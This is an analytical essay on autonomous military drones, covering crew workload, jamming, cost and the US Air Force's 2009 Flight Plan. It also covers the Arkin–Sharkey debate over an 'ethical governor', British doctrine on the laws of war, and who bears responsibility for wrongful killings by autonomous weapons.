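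Under this formula, fan-out depends on what the aircraft are doing. An aircraft in transit might fly unattended for 55 minutes and then need five minutes of attention, which gives a fan-out of 12. An aircraft following a lorry through a town might need three minutes of attention after every 30 seconds alone. Its fan-out is 0.5 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 1.2, so in practice it needs its own operator.

In its Flight Plan, the US Air Force proposed that one pilot and four sensor operators should control up to four aircraft during "benign operations". Four aircraft would otherwise need four pilots and four sensor operators, so the crew would fall from eight people to five. Crews had already flown thousands of combat hours with equipment for controlling several aircraft.

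The two daily sorties in the patrol described above involve 16 hours of transit and 24 hours on station. If one pilot handled four aircraft in transit, the 16 pilot-hours of transit would fall to four, and the daily total would fall from 40 to 28. This 30 per cent saving in pilot-hours would help a force short of pilots, but it amounts to only about 3 per cent of the whole workforce in the table.

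### Links that run short or fail

In 2009 the US Air Force rented most of the satellite capacity for its remote crews from commercial operators, competing with television and telephone companies. It put the price at about $40,000 a year per megahertz, or about $25 million a year for 50 patrols. Regulators had not intended the frequencies mainly for aircraft, so military users had low priority in the United States and might not be allowed to use them in some other countries.

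Autonomy could reduce the amount of data an aircraft needs to send. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, video takes about ten times as much capacity as the signals that control the aircraft. An aircraft that examined its own video and sent only an occasional picture could therefore free about 90 per cent of its link. But the software had to select the pictures that mattered, and in 2011 it could recognise only simple targets. Soldiers on the ground also wanted to see the live video.

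An enemy could also attack the link. The US Air Force listed jamming, interception and physical attack among the dangers to satellite communications, and acknowledged that the Predator and Reaper still used unencrypted data links. The US Department of Defense argued that autonomy would let unmanned systems work where outside control was difficult or impossible, including in caves, under water and in areas with enemy jamming.

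But the Air Force also planned to counter jamming with encryption, better-protected military satellites and relays on high-altitude airships. It intended to keep manned aircraft that could strike important targets, in case it lacked either secure links or "the political will to use autonomous strikes". Autonomy solves only part of the problem, because an aircraft that needs no instructions still needs to know where it is. In 2009 unmanned aircraft relied heavily on satellite navigation, whose weak signals an enemy can also jam.

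The war in Ukraine has shown that the worry about links was justified. Both sides jam radio control and satellite navigation along the front. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and treated Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. These were mostly small, cheap aircraft flown by radio from nearby, so their losses are weak evidence of how well a Reaper's satellite link would withstand jamming.

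Manufacturers have responded to the jamming in two ways. Some drones carry software that locks on to a target the operator has chosen and steers the last few hundred metres after the signal fails. Others trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the operator, which radio jamming cannot affect, so a person stays in control until impact. The planners of 2011 were right about the weakness of the links, but more autonomy has been only one of the remedies. The planners' case for autonomy is stronger for aircraft that fly hundreds of miles, because they cannot use a cable.

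### Speed of decision

Air Force officers often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and try to complete it faster than the enemy. The US Air Force predicted that by 2047 technology could cut the cycle to millionths or billionths of a second. It expected people to increasingly monitor how decisions were carried out instead of taking part in each one. The Air Force thought this speed was essential because its enemies were seeking automation too.

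Air crews had less time to prepare than before. In the 1991 Gulf War, 20 per cent of crews received new targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The share rose to 43 per cent over Yugoslavia in 1999 and to more than 90 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In that invasion, crews were getting new targets after take-off, so planners could no longer examine most targets the day before.

Finding a target could take far longer than deciding to fire. In the hunt for Zarqawi, the search took 6,000 hours and the strike took six minutes. A machine that made the final decision instantly would have saved at most those six minutes, while software that found him in half the time would have saved 3,000 hours of flying. A faster decision might also have done harm, since a crew that can wait has more chance to notice a civilian.

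The argument is much stronger when the target is fast, like the mortar rounds that C-RAM shoots down. A fight between two groups of automated aircraft might be similar, and the Air Force had this sort of future in mind. Anyone who expects the enemy to automate first will find its reasoning hard to reject. But the enemy can reason the same way, and then both sides give up time to think because each fears the other will.

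The U.S. Department of Defense was more cautious about speed than the Air Force. It wanted machines that could adapt faster than an opponent, but warned that autonomy could reduce human attention to matters with "potentially dangerous or lethal consequences". Software that excelled at problems its designers had foreseen might "fail, and fail badly" at others. A fast system can repeat such a mistake several times before anyone stops it.

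### Defended airspace

The Predator and Reaper were much less safe against an enemy with fighters or modern missiles than over Afghanistan. In December 2002, a Predator armed with air-to-air missiles fired at an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter, and the MiG shot it down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Planners first argued that an unmanned aircraft could enter defended airspace without risking a crew, but that applies equally to an aircraft that a person steers throughout. The case for autonomy is that the aircraft may have to operate with little radio contact. A stealthy aircraft is harder to detect if it transmits less, and an enemy with good air defences will probably be good at jamming as well. The US Air Force suggested in 2014 that future aircraft might communicate only in short, timed bursts or when something unusual happened. Between bursts, such an aircraft would have to avoid threats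 and deal with faults on its own.

Autonomy is only part of what an aircraft needs to survive. An aircraft also needs stealth, speed or electronic protection, which cost money whether or not a person is steering. It could fly to a known radar site in radio silence by following a stored route, but this requires far less judgement than hunting for a mobile launcher that might be parked beside a school.

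The Air Force was right that its existing aircraft were vulnerable. In the spring of 2025, Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in about six weeks, according to American officials. These losses are good evidence against flying slow aircraft within range of modern missiles, but they do not show that better software would have saved the Reapers.

### Cost

All the official plans expressed a hope that autonomy would save money. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon would spend $28 billion on unmanned systems through 2015, more than the $25 billion it had spent on them since the 1950s. The Department of Defense had told its managers to treat affordability as at least as important as performance. Using fewer operators and analysts would lower running costs.

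The US Air Force also hoped to save on training. Units with manned aircraft typically sent only a third of them to combat, because crews needed the rest for training. Crews of unmanned aircraft could do nearly all their initial training in simulators, leaving more aircraft for operations. Much of this saving would come from having nobody on board and would not require autonomy.

Autonomy also has costs. The Air Force expected spending on people to move from operations, maintenance and training to design and development. Testing was a particular worry because engineers can check an autopilot against a fairly short list of situations, but an aircraft that chooses its own actions may meet far more than anyone can list. The U.S. Department of Defense warned that without new methods of testing it would face either "extreme cost growth" or limits on what it could put into service. In 2011 no one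 could say whether the savings would exceed these costs, since no one had yet built the more autonomous aircraft or worked out how to test them.

### The Air Force's programme and its results

The Air Force set out its plans for autonomy in the Flight Plan, which its leaders approved in June 2009. General Schwartz said the programme should move toward having one pilot control several aircraft, according to the US Air Force press release *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009).

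Development was to begin with the least controversial functions. The US Air Force planned to demonstrate automatic take-off and landing on the Reaper by late 2010 and to have a limited landing system in service the following year. It gave safety as the reason, since most accidents happen during take-off and landing. It also planned to automate transit flights, and expected this and related changes to reduce the number of operators needed for transit by up to 40 per cent.

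The next step was for aircraft to work in groups. In a swarm, one operator would monitor several partly autonomous aircraft connected by a wireless network. When a soldier asked for a picture of a bridge, the network would select the best-placed aircraft, which would fly there while avoiding the others. A "loyal wingman" would instead accompany a manned aircraft, scouting ahead, attacking air defences or carrying extra weapons for the pilot to use.

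The Air Force wanted to combine many of these abilities in a new medium-sized aircraft called MQ-X, which it was studying as a replacement for the Reaper. It wanted a family of aircraft with interchangeable sensors and weapons from about 2020. Early versions would take off, land and fly to their patrol areas automatically. Later ones would operate in swarms and eventually fight other aircraft and help defend against missiles. For 2025 to 2047, the Air Force imagined automatic refuelling, maintenance and attacks on targets, but political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions about letting machines make lethal decisions.

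*Technology Horizons*, a year-long study that the Air Force's chief scientist published in May 2010, gave the programme further support. The U.S. Department of Defense quoted the study's "single greatest theme" as the need and opportunity for far greater use of autonomous systems in almost everything the Air Force did. The study predicted "potentially enormous" increases in capability, but said that savings in staff and money depended on the Air Force introducing autonomy correctly.

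The Flight Plan assumed that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford it. The second assumption soon proved wrong. MQ-X, the aircraft that was supposed to need fewer people, never reached production. The Air Force shelved it in early 2012, when budgets were tightening, and by 2014 was planning an all-Reaper fleet alongside its Global Hawks.

The US Air Force expanded its patrols by remotely piloted aircraft by adding people, and automation did not end its shortage of crews. In 2014 it reported that it was about to reach 65 patrols. Its staff for these aircraft, counting crews, intelligence personnel and maintainers, had numbered 2,100 in 2005, and it expected to need 9,900 by 2017. In the 2012 financial year it put more crew members through initial training for these aircraft than for fighters and bombers combined. Repeated surges in patrols had also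 forced it to take instructors and equipment away from training. In 2015 the Pentagon cut the number of patrols to 60 because the crews were overstretched.

Schwartz was therefore right that the growth could not go on, but the remedy he proposed had not arrived by 2014. Crews still spent several hours controlling each aircraft in transit, and the Air Force was still proposing a workstation that would let one crew manage several aircraft. This had been among the easiest steps in the 2009 plan. After some early progress, the Air Force had also abandoned Foxhunt, a research project in which small aircraft cooperated to find and follow targets.

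The loyal wingman has fared better, though it took much longer than its supporters hoped. According to Gilmore, Deptula told reporters in 2009 that replacing conventional fighters and their pilots was a long way off. The first two prototypes of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft made their maiden flights in 2025. The Air Force intends them to fly alongside manned fighters and carry additional missiles.

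## Could a machine obey the laws of war?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believed that armed machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought nobody should rely on them to obey those laws. Both men accepted that soldiers sometimes commit crimes, and that no software of the time could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. They disagreed about whether engineers were likely to solve that problem.

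A separate objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it never makes a mistake. People arguing about armed robots often mix this objection with the engineering one, although better software could answer only the latter.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), expected machines to do better than people, though not perfectly. A soldier who suspects that a stranger is about to shoot has a strong reason to shoot first. A commander can accept the loss of a machine, so the machine can wait until the danger is clear. It feels no fear or anger. It may also carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person could. Arkin added that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might discourage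 them.

He also hoped that machines would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress accept information that fits their expectations and disregard the rest. His example was the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The example suits his argument because the ship's instruments correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

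Most of Arkin's evidence about soldiers came from a US Army mental health survey in Iraq. The Army's team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006 (Harben 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). The table gives some of their answers. The torture figures come from a Sun Journal report on the survey, and the others come from Arkin.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
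|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

In addition, 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so, which supports Arkin's view that emotion is part of the problem.

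In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official replied that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. This may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the troops' own reports of hitting people and damaging property.

A better reply is that armies can improve soldiers' conduct through short discussions, which cost far less than a new kind of robot. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed a programme in which officers spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing clips from war films with their own troops. Among soldiers surveyed in one brigade, the share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 per cent before the training to 5.0 per cent about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant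 rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. However, the study had no untrained comparison group, and the training may have made soldiers less willing to admit misconduct.

The survey is also better evidence about infantry than about drones. A Reaper crew in Nevada has no need to fire in self-defence, so the aircraft already has the first advantage that Arkin claimed for autonomy. Arkin answered that distance creates its own problem, which he called "numbed killing". In *War at a Distance*, an article in the RAF's professional journal, Group Captain Clive Blount noted that Sharkey, who had a similar worry about a "Playstation mentality" among remote crews, recognised that his evidence was little more than anecdotal. To show that autonomy would improve on existing drones, Arkin needed a comparison with their crews, which the survey does not provide.

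### The ethical governor

With funding from the US Army's research office, Arkin's team designed software called an ethical governor to keep a robot's attacks within the law. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires the weapon. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

The software works in this order:

1. It collects evidence. The robot's sensors supply a likely identity for the target and a measure of certainty, which has to pass a threshold that people set before the mission. The software turns this and other information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area".
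2. It checks the prohibitions. Each is a logical condition, for example that the target is close to a cultural landmark. If any active prohibition applies, the attack stops. The laws of war sit in permanent memory, where any change needs special two-key permission, and operators load the rules of engagement for each mission.
3. It checks the obligations, which are orders to attack certain kinds of target. At least one has to apply, because the mere absence of a prohibition does not permit the robot to fire.
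4. It estimates the collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries different release positions and looks for the one that does least harm. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon.
5. If any check fails, it holds fire, continues the mission and reports which rule blocked the attack.

In one simulated mission, a drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy was inside the permitted area and no prohibition applied to it. The rules of engagement required the drone to attack convoys, so the governor moved on to choosing a weapon. The team had assumed that a 500-pound guided bomb had a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy, compared with 20 per cent for a Hellfire missile and 2 per cent for a gun.

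The governor first tested release positions for the bomb. It rejected those where the blast would damage the hospital or the flats, and found one that spared both. The bomb might still kill people in the taxi, but the software counted this as low collateral damage. The operators had rated the importance of the targets in the area at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the governor's table allowed low damage at that level, so the drone could fire.

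At an importance of 1, the table allowed no collateral damage. The governor would have rejected the bomb and tried the Hellfire, which was assumed to endanger civilians only within 20 feet. If the taxi was further away than that, the drone could have fired the missile without endangering the taxi, though with a much smaller chance of stopping the convoy. The safety of the people in the taxi therefore depended on a number that somebody had entered before take-off. The order of the search is also questionable, because the governor turns to a less destructive weapon only when the harm from a stronger one exceeds the limit. The legal duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon even when the expected harm is not excessive.

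In another test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack.

The team built a prototype and ran it in a robot simulator, showing that software could apply a list of rules consistently and search for a less harmful shot. The simulation supplied correct identifications, so it did not test whether a drone could recognise a convoy, a hospital or a mourner. The weapon statistics and damage limits were also invented for the demonstration.

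Arkin admitted that the project had not solved the main problem. The "daunting problems" he listed included writing software that could tell combatants from non-combatants, and turning international law into rules that a machine could reason with in time. When Paul Hyman, a technology writer, later asked him whether the Pentagon would use the design, Arkin said that he did not know and that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback". He told Robohub that his laboratory had adapted the idea for health care.

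### Sharkey's reply

Sharkey's criticism centred on the missing identifications. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he pointed out that the governor had no sensors and relied entirely on information from systems that others had yet to invent. It could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He went too far in calling the governor merely a suggestion with no inference engine, since the prototype did contain a program that drew conclusions from its rules, but even correct reasoning from a wrong identification would lead it to attack the wrong person.

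Sharkey thought robots lacked three things they would need to distinguish fighters from civilians. Their sensors might show that something was a human being, but little more. He observed that British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Robots also had no usable definition of a civilian, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which a programmer cannot turn into code. They also lacked the common sense to understand what was happening around them. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond any practical computer, but he conceded in a footnote that an unexpected breakthrough could change his mind.

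His point about definitions is weaker than it looks, because programmers do not need to define a tank for software to recognise one. They can show the software thousands of labelled pictures and let it learn the common features. This works for tanks because they can largely be identified by appearance. A farmer and an insurgent may wear the same clothes and carry the same kind of rifle, so a picture may not show what makes one of them a lawful target. More pictures will not help if the people labelling them cannot tell the two apart.

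Sharkey separated two problems of proportionality. The "easy" one is to reduce the harm from an attack by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this, nicknamed "bugsplat". The "hard" problem is to decide whether to attack at all. He imagined a strike near a school with 200 children, where better software might reduce the number of deaths to 50. A commander could not use that calculation to decide whether the target was worth the lives of 50 children.

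In the simulator, the governor solves the easy problem but leaves the hard one, weighing civilian deaths against military gain, to people who rate the target beforehand. A rating that was sensible in the morning may be wrong by noon if the convoy is found to be carrying wounded men or the battle is already over. A machine that applies a table of such ratings has not made the judgement itself. A defender of the governor could answer that commanders also lack an agreed scale for this judgement, and that a written table at least lets others inspect how they made it, but this is an argument for recording human judgement.

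Sharkey also objected to the project's language. Arkin had given the robot a variable called "guilt", a number that rises each time the robot appears to break a rule. Once the number passes a limit, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and said an honest name would be "weapons disabler". He worried that politicians who heard about guilt and compassion would mistake the robot for a moral being. The warning is fair, but it does not show that the device would fail, because a control mechanism can work without feelings.

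He preferred to spend the money on training soldiers and holding them to account. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) shared his support for a ban and his conclusion about the law, stating that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable of meeting" its standards.

### A tank in the desert and a man with a rifle

Arkin's argument is strong for a tank in an open desert. A sensor can recognise the tank's shape and heat, and nobody needs to define a civilian, because a tank is a military object by nature. If there are no civilians for miles, proportionality hardly arises. The software still has to detect whether the crew is climbing out with their hands up, and to recognise a tank that its own side has captured. These difficulties are real but much narrower than Sharkey's general objection. Somebody also has to establish that there are no civilians in the area, and the people who choose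 where to send the aircraft may be better able to do this than the aircraft.

A radar in the same desert would be about as easy a case. Sharkey's example was the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in hitting it). Harpy detects radar signals, compares them with a list of friendly ones and dives at any radar not on the list. Sharkey noted that it cannot distinguish a radar in an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school. It would correctly identify a radar in the desert or on the school, but that identification is enough only in the desert.

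The man with a rifle in a village is much harder to identify. He may be an insurgent, a policeman or a farmer protecting his sheep. Suppose that 2,000 men in the district carry rifles and 100 of them are insurgents. Suppose also that software analyses how they move, and flags 95 per cent of the insurgents and 5 per cent of the others. It flags 95 insurgents, but also 95 of the other 1,900 men. Half of the men it flags are not insurgents, even though it classifies 95 per cent of the men correctly.

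Human observers with only the software's information would face the same odds, but they can do more to improve those odds, for instance by asking a patrol that knows the village. Arkin answered that the machine need not guess. He told Finn that in uncertain cases a robot could manoeuvre for a better look or wait for a person's assessment. Under the governor's rules, it would hold fire until certainty passed the threshold.

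This is a better answer than Sharkey allowed. A machine that holds fire whenever its identification of a target is uncertain will not deliberately attack civilians. But it may almost never fire in a village, which would give a commander little reason to send it instead of a drone with a crew. Holding fire also protects civilians only when the software detects its own uncertainty. If it classifies a farmer as an insurgent with high confidence, the later checks will not catch the error.

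### The British position

In its 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence treated the question as mainly one of performance. It said an aircraft could lawfully fire without human authority if its software properly assessed the legal principles of military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality. On this view, an attack must meet the same legal standard whether a person or a machine decides to make it.

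The ministry was not entirely consistent, since later in the same note it said that a human in the loop had been "a legal requirement" but that this was now eroding. Not all readers of Additional Protocol I agree that the law allows either a human or a machine to decide. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a work on testing language models in simulated military decisions, interprets Article 57 as requiring humans to plan and decide an attack. A commander who sends out an autonomous aircraft might meet that requirement, since he has planned something, but it is open to dispute whether he has decided to attack a target he has never heard of.

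In practice, the ministry thought legal compliance would be a "severe technological challenge" in all but the simplest situations. Applying the principles of distinction and proportionality was likely to involve ambiguity and so require sophisticated judgement. Testing and certifying the software would also be slow and extremely expensive. A machine would probably need artificial intelligence, which was then supposedly five to 15 years away. Until then, the ministry expected people to keep a role at key stages of any mission involving weapons, except for a few niche tasks.

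The note also considered whether a machine's lack of feeling would help or harm. It observed that a robot sees no moral difference between a school bus and a tank, and does not know why it is attacking either. It also observed that a robot cannot hate, and so could not commit a massacre in anger as American troops did at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Blount, who drew on the same research, made both points and wrote that a robot cannot experience the "red mist". Both points are correct, and they describe the same indifference, which prevents a massacre in anger but would not stop a machine from carrying out one that somebody had ordered, or had programmed by mistake. At My Lai, a helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and fleeing villagers to stop the killing.

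### How the forecast turned out

The ministry's forecast for artificial intelligence implied a date between 2016 and 2026. Its accuracy can't be measured exactly without a definition of the term, but on an ordinary understanding it was about right. Months after Sharkey published his article, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and learned recognition soon replaced much of the hand-written kind. By 2026, vision language models could describe a photograph in sentences, and police in London were using cameras to look for wanted people in crowds, a task similar to one the ministry had classed as difficult in 2011.

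Models still had particular weaknesses in recognising military objects. *SAMChat* (2025) describes a project to train a small model to recognise missile sites in satellite pictures. The researchers asked a general-purpose model to describe each picture, and they needed a separate category for sites that a human expert had identified as military but the model had described without any military terms. A missile site is large and does not move, so it is easier to recognise than a man in a village. Specialised training may well correct the fault, as the project intended, but a model that describes photographs fluently cannot be assumed to notice what matters to a soldier.

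Engineers who check an image classifier have to find out whether its mistakes follow a pattern, for instance whether it fails in snow. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO wrote in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that this still depended on people slowly inspecting the mistakes by hand. They tried to speed up the work with a vision language model. On non-military pictures, the model found faults that they had added deliberately. On military pictures, it grouped the images by their surroundings, but its descriptions of different groups overlapped. If testers struggle to find out where a classifier fails, they will also struggle to set a threshold at which the governor should hold fire.

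Deciding who counts as a fighter is harder, and Israel has reportedly used software to help do it. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources, anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said a check of a sample had found the system about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said the system was a database for comparing intelligence. By the magazine's account, people still approved the strikes, and the system worked mainly from data about people's lives, not from a camera. That choice of data suggests that even its designers did not expect a picture to be enough to identify a fighter.

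Even with better software, somebody still has to decide how many civilian deaths are too many. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* judges language models' choices against a threshold for acceptable civilian harm taken from American military practice, because the law doesn't specify a number. Arkin's team had made up a table for the same purpose.

The ministry was therefore roughly right about when artificial intelligence would arrive, but it overestimated how much the technology would resolve. Sharkey was too pessimistic about machine vision, at least for objects with a distinctive appearance. His doubts about villages have held up better because they rested mainly on facts that a camera cannot record.

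### Should a machine decide even if it could?

Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it passed every test of accuracy. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that Sharkey helped to found in 2009, took this view of machines deciding to use violent force. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* explains that the group did not claim to derive its belief from existing law, philosophy or science, but "declared a new principle". This is candid, and it means that no advance in target recognition could refute the group's position. But it gives people who do not already share the principle little reason to adopt it.

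The philosopher Robert Sparrow, another founder of the group, tried to supply a reason in *Robots and respect* (2016). He thought the ethical case for machine targeting was stronger than critics had admitted, at least in restricted settings, but argued that such targeting still fails to respect the enemy's humanity. In his view, the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians expresses a relationship between people, in addition to limiting deaths. In that relationship, the attacker recognises his target as a human being and has a reason for attacking him in particular.

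Sparrow's objection applies even to the tank in the desert, where the objection about accuracy is weakest. The men inside are lawful targets, and the software may identify them correctly, but Sparrow is troubled that no person has considered them. His objection does not apply to shooting down a missile in flight, as ship-defence guns do, because nobody is inside it.

The most obvious reply to the argument from dignity is that machines might kill fewer civilians. If a machine killed 10 civilians where soldiers would have killed 20, insisting on soldiers would mean 10 more deaths for the sake of respect, which those 10 people would probably not have wanted. A defender of human decision has to accept the extra deaths or deny that there would be any. Accepting them is not absurd, since many people would refuse, for the same kind of reason, to let software sentence a murderer to death, however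 rarely it erred. But the extra deaths are a serious objection in war, and anyone who relies on dignity ought to say how many they would accept.

Others point out that war was impersonal long before robots. A gunner firing at a grid reference sees none of the people he kills, and a drone crew that watches a man for hours may know him better than any gunner would. But the gunner at least chooses the place and time of the attack, whereas an autonomous aircraft might choose the place, time and target while its commander is not supervising it.

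Mercy raises a related difficulty. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The law allowed him to fire, but he no longer saw a fascist, only a man in difficulty. A governor like Arkin's would allow the shot unless someone had written a rule against firing in such a case.

Arkin's own evidence can support this objection. He cites a wartime study by S. L. A. Marshall, which reported that only 15 per cent of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions, as a sign that people make unreliable fighters. Historians have since disputed Marshall's figures. If the figures are even partly right, some of those men may have been unwilling to kill, and using machines would remove that restraint along with fear and anger.

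A supporter of autonomy can reply that the law does not require mercy, and that an army could program its machines to hold fire more often than the law demands. The discretion that let Orwell spare a man also lets other soldiers shoot prisoners, so a society might reasonably give up some mercy to prevent a greater amount of cruelty. The survey from Iraq shows how common mistreatment can be, but nobody has a comparable count of the people soldiers spared when they could lawfully have killed them.

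Much of the disagreement about dignity is about whether the robot itself does the killing. Sparrow acknowledges that the strongest form of his argument depends on the view that it does. Arkin disagrees. In a paper published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, he described autonomy as delegating decisions to a machine that people have already programmed, and said that a human gives the robot its mission. On this view, the robot is a complicated tool, and the person who sent it owes the enemy respect.

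That answer works best when the mission is narrow. A commander who orders an aircraft to destroy the three tanks in a photograph has clearly decided to attack those tanks. But if he orders it to attack any armed insurgent in a valley over the next two days, he has chosen only a category of target, and the aircraft may attack someone he would have spared.

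## Who would answer for a wrongful killing?

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous aircraft over a valley for two days, programmed to attack lorries carrying rockets. It destroys a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes and kills three farmers, and no person had looked at the lorry before the attack. The farmers' relatives might want someone to go to prison, to receive compensation, or simply to know who was to blame.

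Much of the early writing on autonomous weapons did not distinguish between criminal, civil and moral responsibility. Criminal responsibility allows a court to punish a person, and for a war crime the court usually needs proof that the person intended the wrong or knew it would follow. Civil responsibility is a duty to pay for harm, and it can fall on a company or a state, sometimes even when no one was at fault. Moral responsibility means that somebody deserves blame, whatever a court might decide.

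### The responsibility gap

The problem got its name from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about learning machines in general. Matthias started from the rule that people answer for what they can control. A manufacturer tells the buyer how a machine will behave, and a buyer who uses it as described takes over both the control and the responsibility. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

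A machine that learns while in use does not fit this rule. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control over such a machine to be fairly held responsible for what it did. He added that a machine learning by trial and error is bound to make errors, so these errors are not simply product defects.

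This argument is persuasive about the particular hole, but less persuasive about the decision to send out a vehicle that learns by trial and error. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a lift company might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without a proper warning. He called this "a different point", but for weapons it is close to the main point, because an army can choose not to send one.

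### Sparrow's argument

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argued that armies should not use the most advanced weapons of this kind. His example is an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not misidentified them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should face one here. His argument runs as follows:

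1. An army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. To kill people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are owed an explanation. Sparrow allowed for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong target. A machine that learns may also make choices that they could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compared them to parents whose children have left home.
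3. It is not fair to hold the commander responsible either. His orders influence such a machine, but they do not determine what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it. People could destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that aroused their sympathy, or their remorse if it proved innocent.
5. Since nobody can fairly be held responsible, using the machine in war is wrong.

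The third step is the most doubtful. Sparrow conceded that a merely unpredictable machine resembles long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who ordered the fire is responsible. He thought the comparison failed once a machine really chose its own targets, but he did not say what real choice is, because free will was too large a topic for the paper. His argument therefore applies only to a machine with enough of a mind to relieve its commander of responsibility, but not enough to bear that responsibility itself. He accepted that existing weapons were not like this, and no aircraft flying in 2011 was either.

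Sparrow used child soldiers to show that such a middle position is possible. A child can decide whom to shoot, so his commander does not fully control him, but he is too young to be fully to blame. The comparison is good, but it also suggests an answer to Sparrow. In March 2012 the International Criminal Court, in its first verdict, convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. The court did not have to decide who was responsible for each shot the children fired. The law could likewise make it a crime to deploy a machine that nobody can control.

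Sparrow's conclusion is also milder than the five steps suggest. He accepted that an army could declare the commander responsible, but thought this would sometimes punish an officer for something he could not control. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expected faster combat and vulnerable data links to push armies to drop the requirement. *Just War and Robots' Killings*, a 2016 reply, rejects his first premise. It argues that respect for the enemy does not require an individual to be responsible for every death, and that the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

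### The last person to give the order

The UK Ministry of Defence adopted the solution Sparrow considered unfair. Under its 2011 doctrine note, legal responsibility stays with "the last person to issue the command authorising a specific activity". In the valley, that is the commander who sent the aircraft, unless someone later ordered an attack on that particular lorry.

The ministry acknowledged that this rule assumes the aircraft will behave predictably after the order. It doubted that this would be true on long, complex missions, so it inferred that the person responsible would have to keep supervising throughout. An armed aircraft would therefore need a two-way data link, though not necessarily a continuous one. A complex weapon would probably also need a log of authorisations and decisions, so that lawyers could later reconstruct what had happened.

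These precautions are sensible, but they conflict with the planners' hope that the aircraft could keep working under jamming. If the aircraft may still attack hours after the link fails, the commander is responsible for an attack he could not have stopped. The ministry could avoid this by making the aircraft hold fire whenever it was out of contact, but an enemy could then protect his lorries by jamming the link.

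According to the note, if the practice for manned aircraft continued, designers' responsibilities would end once the authorities had certified the system. But certification covers only the safety and soundness of the aircraft, such as whether releasing a missile damages it, and not how the weapon is used. Software that mistakes pipes for rockets could therefore be certified, and the commander would answer for the result. The separate legal review of new weapons might catch the fault if the reviewers tested whether the software could tell pipes from rockets.

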